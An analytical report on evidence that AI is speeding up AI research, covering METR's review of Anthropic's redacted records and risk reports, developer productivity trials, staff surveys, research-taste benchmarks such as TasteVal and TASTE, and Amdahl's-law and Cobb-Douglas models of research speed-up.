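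The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training methods are getting), forecasts for future models and details of the bottlenecks. These would help most in determining cause. For example, if the records showed training methods improving twice as fast while the number of researchers barely grew, AI would be the likely explanation. METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

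*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic had said in June that human code review was already holding up its engineers. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't find out how METR weighed problems like this.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. He also wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", which is close to METR's own position.

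Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR, which was to carry out the check, had not yet reached a conclusion.

### The August risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that they automate research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the first one in May and agreed that this risk was very low for the models of the time, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had based much of its case on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it.

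The second report came out in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, points out that Anthropic's models had by then reached the top of its best tests of research tasks. The tests could no longer measure the models' shortcomings, so the company had to rely more on estimates of how fast its research was moving. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes the report as saying that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged code. The report also said that AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

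METR could compare the public wording, "less than two", with the private version. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

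The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, and it mattered only because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the report's conclusion that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

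### Anthropic's threshold

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other resources.

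METR's estimate can't be applied directly to this test because METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's models improved faster than average during part of that period, a doubling by METR's measure would be less than a doubling by the policy's. Cotra nevertheless concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

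Anthropic was more cautious at first, writing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This was in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It said explicitly that it had not relied on what it had observed from current models.

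The policy allows this, because either an observation or an expectation is enough. But that makes the announcement partly a forecast, so it adds little to the evidence that AI has already doubled the pace. Nobody outside the company can check the forecast, because Anthropic redacted its predictions for future models from METR's report.

### Commercial motives

A company about to sell shares has a reason to tell investors that its product is speeding up its own development. The same claim can also help it recruit staff and persuade customers that a better model is always on the way. Sceptics therefore have good reason to discount figures such as lines of code, which the companies chose, measured and published themselves.

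Anthropic also has reasons to play down the speed-up. If it crosses a safety threshold, regulators and critics have grounds to ask why it doesn't slow down, and a detailed account of what works would help its rivals. In August the public report was less dramatic than the private one, whereas a company simply seeking hype would be expected to do the reverse. The companies have also volunteered several of the strongest objections to their own numbers, including that lines of code measure quantity over quality.

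METR has no shares to sell, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These conflicts of interest are modest compared with those of a company evaluating itself. A second evaluator with access to the same unredacted records could check METR's judgement without Anthropic having to publish anything that would help a competitor.

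## Surveys, expert ratings and productivity trials

Company records show how much work people and agents do, but not how much would have been done without AI. Researchers can ask people to estimate the difference, or they can run a randomised trial, which randomly determines when people may use AI. METR used both methods on the same group in 2025 and got opposite results.

### A trial of early-2025 tools

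Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and its code ran to 1.1 million lines. The trial worked like this:

1. A developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a reported bug. Longer jobs had to be split into pieces of two hours or less.
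2. The developer predicted how long each job would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. If so, the developer could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
4. The developer did the job, made any changes that a reviewer asked for, and reported the total time.

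Defining each task before random assignment matters because AI can inflate the measures used in earlier studies of real programming work, such as lines of code or submitted changes. Those studies found gains of 14% to 51%.

Over 246 jobs, the developers' average time was 19% longer with AI allowed than without it. Beforehand, they had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning experts predicting 38%.

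The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but a 20% saving is well outside that range. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. People who know a large codebase well may gain little from an assistant that lacks that knowledge. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before.

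The 19% figure is now out of date as a measurement of AI tools, but the developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant. After about 15 tasks each, roughly half of them with AI, they were wrong about whether it had sped them up or slowed them down.

### Why the next trial went wrong

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (with an interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

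METR nevertheless thinks that newer tools speed programmers up. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a "material acceleration" and calls the trial method "now unreliable", because developers had come to rely on AI and did not want to risk being randomly assigned to work without it. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One left out any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

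Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, seven take 95 minutes each and three take 20 minutes each.

| | Time by hand | Time with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten jobs | 1,000 minutes | 725 minutes | 27.5% |
| The seven jobs the developer submits | 700 minutes | 665 minutes | 5% |

If the developer keeps the three best jobs for AI out of the trial, the trial will show a saving of 5%, though the true figure is 27.5%. This happens even if the coin toss is fair, and adding more jobs of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The result also leaves out people who refuse to take part, such as a colleague who saves 60% on everything.

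METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more of the keenest AI users. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people tend to abandon the longest tasks, this also makes working without AI look faster than it is.

Agents also make time harder to measure. A developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, then work on something else for 50 minutes while it runs. The job took an hour by the clock and 10 minutes of the developer's attention, and the trial's basic measure could refer to either.

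METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the time AI saves. But some developers said they now choose tasks that suit an agent, so the hours saved may overstate what they gained.

Each alternative has drawbacks. Giving everyone the same task, as METR did in its pilot comparing two Claude models, prevents people from holding jobs back, but the result then depends on which task the experimenters pick. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also remove the reason to hold jobs back, but it would give the most enthusiastic AI users even more reason to stay out of the study and would require more people to detect the same effect.

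### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students, using more careful questions than usual. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work was ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

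The gap makes sense if AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works as usual for the other 36 hours. Without AI, the same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic is working 3.9 times as fast. But the website may be worth very little, and the academic would not have made it without AI. Value is more useful than speed for judging the progress of AI research, though it's harder for people to estimate.

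METR asked about value in three ways: how many months equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would need as a replacement, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. The third answer should be the reciprocal of the first, but it wasn't, so even a careful respondent's figure depends noticeably on the phrasing.

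There are other reasons to discount the answers. Of the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, two had public work that METR could check, and METR is confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the early-2025 trial, although they may also have overcorrected. The sample isn't representative either, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

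Respondents also put the value of their work at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times a year later. The 2025 figure is close to what developers in the first trial had expected, which was to take 24% less time, or work 1.32 times as fast. They turned out to be slower. The two groups are different, so this doesn't prove that the survey's respondents were wrong about 2025. But because the trial contradicted the developers' forecast, the similarity between the two figures is poor evidence that the survey's figure is right.

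### Polls of Anthropic's staff

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on without AI, which should exclude extras like the academic's website. However, METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys tend to think of the work they do now that they have AI, which would inflate their estimates.

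Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition. It still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

The poll was at least much larger than Anthropic's earlier surveys about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which each had fewer than 20 respondents. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR objected to the staff survey's size, framing and coarse answer options. METR accepted the report's conclusion of very low risk because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

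Small samples are especially weak evidence that something is rare. Even if 17% of all staff thought a model could do a junior researcher's job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in 20. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a group this small. Respondents would answer "no" to a yes-or-no question of this kind whether the model could do a tenth of the job or nine tenths.

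The trials and surveys are easier to compare when all the figures are speeds relative to working without AI:

| Group | Period | Their own estimate | Measured in a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 open-source developers | Early 2025 | 1.25 times | 0.84 times (0.72 to 0.98) |
| 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | No overall figure | 1.22 times (0.92 to 1.61) |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | No overall figure | 1.04 times (0.92 to 1.18) |
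| 349 technical workers | February to April 2026 | 3 times | Not measured |
| 130 Anthropic research staff | March 2026 | 4 times the output | Not measured |

Only the group in the top row has both kinds of figure, and METR knows of no other study that collected both from the same people on the same measure. Those developers' real speed was about two thirds of what they believed. If people still overestimate by that much, the survey's threefold gain is really about twofold, but nobody knows whether they do. The overestimate may be smaller now if tools that do a whole job unaided are easier to judge than tools that suggest code, or larger if people have forgotten how long the job used to take.

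### Rating tasks one by one

A single figure for a person's whole job also hides which parts of it AI has taken over. For its list of more than sixty AI R&D tasks, Epoch AI published ratings of how far AI had automated each one by June 2026:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
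| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Claude was working at about level 4 when it diagnosed the crashing training jobs at Anthropic, since an engineer gave it a short request and it found the cause itself. A rating has to reflect the level at which AI usually handles training failures, and one such success doesn't establish that.

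The ratings are the personal judgments of three researchers. Epoch AI published the list in a newsletter where its staff share more informal views, and does not necessarily endorse it. The researchers suggest others could improve on the ratings with tests inside AI companies, or use the list to survey AI researchers about each task separately.

An average of such ratings would be hard to interpret. If every task rates a 3, a person is closely involved throughout. But the average is also 3 if AI does half the tasks by itself (a 5) and people do the rest almost unaided (a 1). The share of tasks that AI has automated has a different weakness, because it depends on how finely someone divides the work. Epoch AI's researchers deliberately divided tasks that call for research "taste" more finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will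 manage those. Each of these decisions therefore counts as much as a task that might take an engineer a week.

### From one person's work to the pace of research

Self-reports are good evidence of things people know directly, such as whether they use AI every day and which tasks they give it. They can also reveal a trend if people's errors stay about the same size from one survey to the next. METR's figures for 2025, 2026 and 2027 don't meet this condition, because respondents gave all three at once, recalling 2025, reporting 2026 from experience and forecasting 2027. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would also show how well they predicted their own gains.

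Expectations are even weaker evidence. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The OpenAI study covers scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, so they had already chosen to use the product.

Even an accurate estimate of personal output would not measure the pace of research. In March, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in their output, while METR later estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The figures cover different periods and use different baselines, but both could be right, because a researcher who produces four times as much may still have to wait for something else.

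Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in many fields and found signs that hypotheses are waiting to be tested. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. Yet about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

Research can speed up even as the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with 10 hypotheses a month and test 8. With AI, it comes up with 16 and tests 10. It gets 25% more results, but its backlog grows by 6 a month instead of 2. Testing now limits its progress even more clearly than before, and a tool that suggested still more hypotheses would not increase the number of results.

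Many of these scientists need physical experiments. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has helped less with these. AI researchers run their experiments on computers, but they have to share a limited supply of chips. Anthropic describes a similar backlog among its own employees, who now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

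## Evidence on choosing research problems

People in AI often call skill at choosing what to work on "research taste", but the phrase covers three separate abilities: picking the next step within a project, judging existing proposals, and coming up with questions worth asking. An AI system could be good at one of these and poor at the others. Nearly all the evidence is about the first two.

### Choosing the next step

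Anthropic tested next-step decisions using records of its own researchers' work with Claude Code between January and March 2026. The researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. The test had three steps:

1. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour, which sent the session off course before it recovered.
2. It showed a Claude model the session up to that moment and asked what the model would do next.
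3. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step.

Anthropic's best model in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, beat the researcher 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

These moments were selected because the researcher had made a poor choice at each one. If there had been only one good and one bad direction each time, a coin toss would have beaten the researcher half the time. Real sessions offer many possible steps, which makes guessing harder, but 51% still doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 had the judgment of Anthropic's staff.

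The test also leaves out the moments when researchers chose well. If a researcher got 90 of 100 decisions right, a model that beat the researcher in 64% of the other 10 would prevent only about six detours, even if every better choice avoided one. If the model also made a mistake in 10% of the 90 cases that the researcher got right, it would cause nine new detours, and the project would go worse with the model in charge. Anthropic acknowledges that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison between models and researchers, and uses the human choice as a baseline for comparing models.

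The judge's hindsight is another problem. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to predict where they would have led. Since it knew what eventually worked, it may have favoured any suggestion that resembled the solution, including lucky guesses. It may also have undervalued sensible checks that would have found nothing.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) illustrates how closely people can agree about a research decision once they know its outcome. Human reviewers chose between two research directions on 100 questions, then saw what had happened and said which decision had been better. At this second stage, they agreed with the benchmark's label in 170 of the 172 cases where they expressed a clear preference. Because they had already seen the outcomes, their agreement is little evidence that anyone could have known the right answer beforehand.

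These flaws matter less when comparing models, because each was tested on the same moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is about 17 more wins out of 129. If the two models had been tested on separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

### A test that runs the experiments

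Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, avoided the hindsight problem by running the experiments that the models proposed. They set eight AI research problems in areas such as selecting training data. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent implements it and reports the result, and the model then decides what to try next. Since every model works with the same coding agent, differences in the results should mostly reflect the choice of experiments.

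Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had the same coding agent and the same 40 hours on one chip. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best expert's attempt at each problem served as the baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach the same score

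Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest ratio, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, the model needs about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40 hours. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so recent models reach a good result much faster. Final scores, which ignore how much computing time a model used, have improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration.

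TasteVal is the best evidence so far that AI can make good research decisions, but each problem came with a quick and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and how it was calculated on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts never tried this version, so they might also have done worse without a score.

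The models also did less than the strongest experts to rule out chance results. Those experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. In the Princeton-led shadow evaluation, agents made a similar mistake by dropping promising ideas after one small test.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the models' submissions by novelty. It found no major component that was new to the literature, either in these or in the experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known techniques, 20% followed existing recipes and 8% modified a known technique. Nobody needed to invent anything to do well within 40 hours of computing, so the result doesn't show whether models could do so if a problem required it.

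### Judging whether a plan is sound

Anyone choosing a research project has to judge the plan without seeing any results. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether twelve models could recognise plans whose experiments would not properly test their hypothesis. They took 1,099 papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026 and removed the results, leaving the hypothesis and the experimental plan. The original reviewers had scored 641 of the papers high for soundness and 458 low.

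On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 36% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had been the best at distinguishing sound proposals from unsound ones under the standard instructions, rejected every proposal under the strict ones.

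Suppose an AI system generates 100 proposals, 20 of them sound, and runs only those that a model approves:

| Filter | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Average model, standard instructions | 18 | 59 | 24% |
| Average model, strict instructions | 7 | 16 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4, standard instructions | 15 | 28 | 35% |

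Under standard instructions, the average model is barely better than using no filter. Strict instructions save a good deal of computing but discard nearly two thirds of the sound ideas.

The original reviewers had seen the papers' results, which could have influenced their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound, so the original reviewers' knowledge of the results doesn't explain why the models approved so many. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well another expert would have done.

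The models can recognise obvious flaws. When Ho and colleagues gave 100 sound proposals experiments that badly mismatched their hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It has more trouble recognising subtler problems. All twelve models date from May 2026 or earlier, so current models may do better.

### Judging which plan is better

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

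Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. Scores from researchers outside that discussion agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed 60% of the time.

People found the task difficult too. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that researchers were highly confident in after discussion, and higher still when the scores were far apart. The 77% therefore comes from relatively clear cases that people had discussed, while each model worked alone. The labels are also opinions about proposals that nobody carried out.

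With only 92 pairs, luck can make a large difference. If a model guesses every time, its expected score is 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or 5.2 percentage points. It will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so Fable 5 is right at the edge of what guessing can produce. If 19 models all guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one got 55 or more of the 92 pairs right, which is 60%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the pairs share only 50 proposals between them and a model that misjudges one proposal can lose several pairs.

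The human estimate has a margin of error of about nine points because Baig and colleagues could check only 85 of the pairs. People probably did better than the best model, but the test is too small to rank the models.

An AI system that is good at other kinds of work may not be good at judging proposals. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at this, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

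Some of the models' errors have little to do with research judgment. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's estimate of which one experts preferred by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals were written for different questions. If that figure and its overall accuracy of 60% come from the same runs, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

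Other studies of AI judges have found similar problems. *Ideation Arena* (2026) tested eleven judges on pairs of research ideas, showing them each pair in both orders. Ten judges gave the same verdict both times in 71% to 93% of cases, while the oldest, GPT-4o, did so in 45%. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that AI judges agreed less with a human panel's ranking of proposals than individual human reviewers did, even though some of the AI judges' scores were close to the panel's average. For example, if a panel gives two proposals 6.4 and 6.6 and an AI judge gives them 6.6 and 6.4, each score is off by only 0.2, but the ranking is reversed.

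Agreeing with experts would not be enough either, because experts can misjudge a plan. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI-written ideas looked novel but were less feasible, and could fall further short of their promise once someone carried them out.

### Coming up with questions worth asking

Chen and colleagues, in their July 2026 survey, divide direction-setting into two problems. One is verification, such as working out whether an idea has succeeded, which more reliable evaluators would help with. The other, which comes earlier, is choosing what is worth evaluating. Their ranking of evaluators, from proof checkers down to a model's confidence in its own answers, does not apply to that choice.

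A system can do very well on a problem that is no longer worth solving. Suppose engineers ask an agent to reduce the memory one training step needs. After two weeks of steady gains, the company adopts a training method that omits the step. The agent's score can keep rising even though its work is now useless. Measuring memory more accurately would not reveal this. Someone has to notice the change and ask whether the goal still makes sense.

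Almost no test measures the ability to choose research problems, partly because there are no known correct answers to grade against. A question may prove its worth only after years of work, and the result depends on the skill and luck of the people who pursue it. Researchers rarely learn what would have happened if they had pursued a different question. The value of a question also depends on who is asking. An experiment that needs thousands of chips may be an excellent choice for a large company but useless to a university group. A good idea also loses much of its value if another team is about to finish the same work.

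Researchers have tried several substitutes. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gives models 80 pairs of possible research directions, each with one that a paper's authors chose and one alternative. This can show whether models share the authors' preferences, but the authors may have chosen badly. The models also don't have to think of a direction themselves.

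Jaffe and Sherburn write that other benchmarks check whether models' ideas match later high-impact papers. This comes closer to measuring how well models choose research problems, but it counts a good idea as a failure if nobody pursued it. A model's training data may also have included information about the later work.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and know of none that measured whether a system carries its research methods over when its goal changes. For instance, an agent might learn to repeat experiments with surprising results while working on one problem, then have to learn the same lesson again on the next.

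A fairer test of how well AI systems generate research questions would have both AI systems and researchers propose questions, choose at random which ones to pursue, and give every project the same resources. Experts who didn't know where the questions came from would then judge what each project had achieved.

Such a test would have to be large. If 10% of one group's questions led to something valuable, compared with 20% of the other's, the rule of thumb for comparing two groups gives 16 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.1², or about 200 projects in each. Agents could carry out the projects for far less money than people, but each agent in the shadow evaluation could spend $3,000 on its model. At that rate, 400 projects would cost up to $1.2 million before computing costs. Weak execution could also hide the value of good questions.

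### Solving a famous problem is a different skill

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematical problems. These are major achievements, but they are not evidence about how well the model chooses problems. Mathematicians had already posed the open problems, argued for their importance and agreed on what would count as a solution.

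A solver may still need very good judgment, for example to decide which intermediate results to aim for or when to give up on an approach. These decisions resemble choosing the next step within a project. To show it can choose a problem, an AI system would have to pose a question that mathematicians had overlooked and that turned out to be worth their time.

### How much planning agents do

OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of research tasks to classify the text its researchers' coding agents produced. The agents' output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of it.

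The amount of text is a poor measure of a decision's importance. If an agent writes 20,000 words of code and then recommends the next experiment in 100 words, planning makes up only half a percent of its output, but the recommendation could matter more than all the code. Fortune (2026) described planning as a minimal share of "the work researchers hand off", but measuring text can't support a claim that strong.

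Even a reliable figure for delegated planning would show only what researchers ask agents to do. Researchers may do their own planning because agents do it badly, because they enjoy it, or because managers expect them to take responsibility for it. OpenAI could learn more by recording how often researchers follow an agent's suggestion about what to work on, and how those projects turn out.

People also give direction after handing over a task. OpenAI reports that, over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be anything from correcting a file name to abandoning the whole approach, so this figure doesn't show how much judgment people supplied.

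### The dispute over research taste

Anthropic argues that a lack of research taste may not hold AI back for long. Ideas that transform the field, such as the Transformer design behind current frontier models, come years apart. In between, most progress is incremental. Researchers make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is already good at that kind of work. Anthropic also suggests that taste may be like explaining jokes or solving linguistic riddles, which AI systems failed at for a time and then learned. Even if AI never acquires good taste, people could concentrate on setting directions, and each could guide far more work.

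TasteVal supports part of this argument, because the models it tested were better than experts at choosing experiments, without inventing anything new. However, the experiments were small, and the researchers who designed the benchmark also supplied the problems. Incremental progress at a large company also requires someone to choose which of many possible improvements should get thousands of chips. That choice may be difficult even when every candidate is a modest extension of existing work.

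The opposing view is that judgment about which problems to work on matters most, and that nobody knows how to train it where results can't be checked. In maths, a program can score each answer within seconds, so a model can learn from millions of attempts. A research programme may take years to produce results, and there are far fewer examples to learn from. Anthropic takes this objection seriously and considers it "genuinely unclear" whether current methods could produce good judgment of this kind.

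In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post about automating safety research, frmsaul (2026) argues that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving and why. Some questions are hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. frmsaul still favours more benchmarks for safety research, because automating the measurable work would give researchers more time for the rest.

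An AI system can also be good at solving problems but bad at judging what matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. This is one commentator's assessment of one model, and understanding a request is easier than choosing a research programme. But training that mainly rewards high scores from graders could plausibly produce this imbalance.

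Research taste can probably be trained to some extent without a reliable check. People develop it from a few projects of their own, criticism from colleagues and the example of others, none of which provides a precise score. AI developers can also train models on imperfect substitutes. grandeaihub-digest's *Today's Overview* (2026) describes a model trained on 700,000 pairs of papers, each containing one with many citations and one with few. The model predicted a paper's impact better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did, including in later years and unfamiliar fields. A second model then learned to propose ideas that the first one rated highly.

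Whether this counts as taste depends on how well citations reflect the value of research. *TastyBench*, an earlier test, found that leading models were poor at predicting how quickly papers would gain citations, but its developers suspected that citations were a flawed measure. Papers on fashionable topics attract citations partly because many people work on those topics. A model that learns to predict citations may therefore recommend crowded topics over neglected ones, where an extra project could be more valuable.

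If research taste improves along with general capability, new models should do better on tests like TASTE without special training. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still scored close to chance, but TASTE is so small that it could easily miss a real improvement. By one rule of thumb, distinguishing a model that agrees with experts 60% of the time from one that agrees 70% of the time could take about 360 independent pairs, nearly four times as many as TASTE contains.

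## Models of how automated tasks affect the pace of AI progress

Suppose AI takes over the coding, the experiments and the analysis, while people go on choosing the problems. Amdahl's law gives the simplest estimate of how much faster research then goes:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times as fast that part becomes.

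If AI makes half of the work on a 100-hour project 8 times as fast, the project takes 50 + 6.25 hours, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI makes 95% of the work 100 times as fast, the project takes 5 + 0.95 hours, a speed-up of about 17, and the five hours of human work account for 84% of the total. Making the automated part 1,000 times as fast would raise the overall speed-up only to about 20, whereas automating half of the remaining human work, still at 100 times the speed, would raise it to about 29.

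Because p is a share of time, the number of automated tasks can be a very misleading measure of the speedup. If AI does 57 of a project's 60 tasks but the other three used to take half the total time, the project can go at most twice as fast.

### When people shift their effort

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed mix of work. But when code becomes easier to write, researchers write more of it, perhaps to run a check they would once have skipped. The extra code has some value, though usually less than the code they needed anyway.

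Kwa allowed for this when estimating what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code means for research. The simplest version of the analysis uses a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that this was half. Eight times as much code, with the same amount of other work, then multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Amdahl's law gives 1.8 for the same eightfold speed-up in coding, because it doesn't let extra code make up for a shortage of anything else.

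How far it can do so depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Above 1, they are reasonable replacements. Kwa tried a range of values:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Implied speed-up in coding | Implied share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
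|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The uplift hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, because any assumption about this has to fit the eightfold rise in code output. If code were a poor replacement, researchers would spend less time on it, so coding would have had to become enormously faster for output to rise that much. That would also have freed a lot of time for everything else. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how much time its researchers now spend coding.

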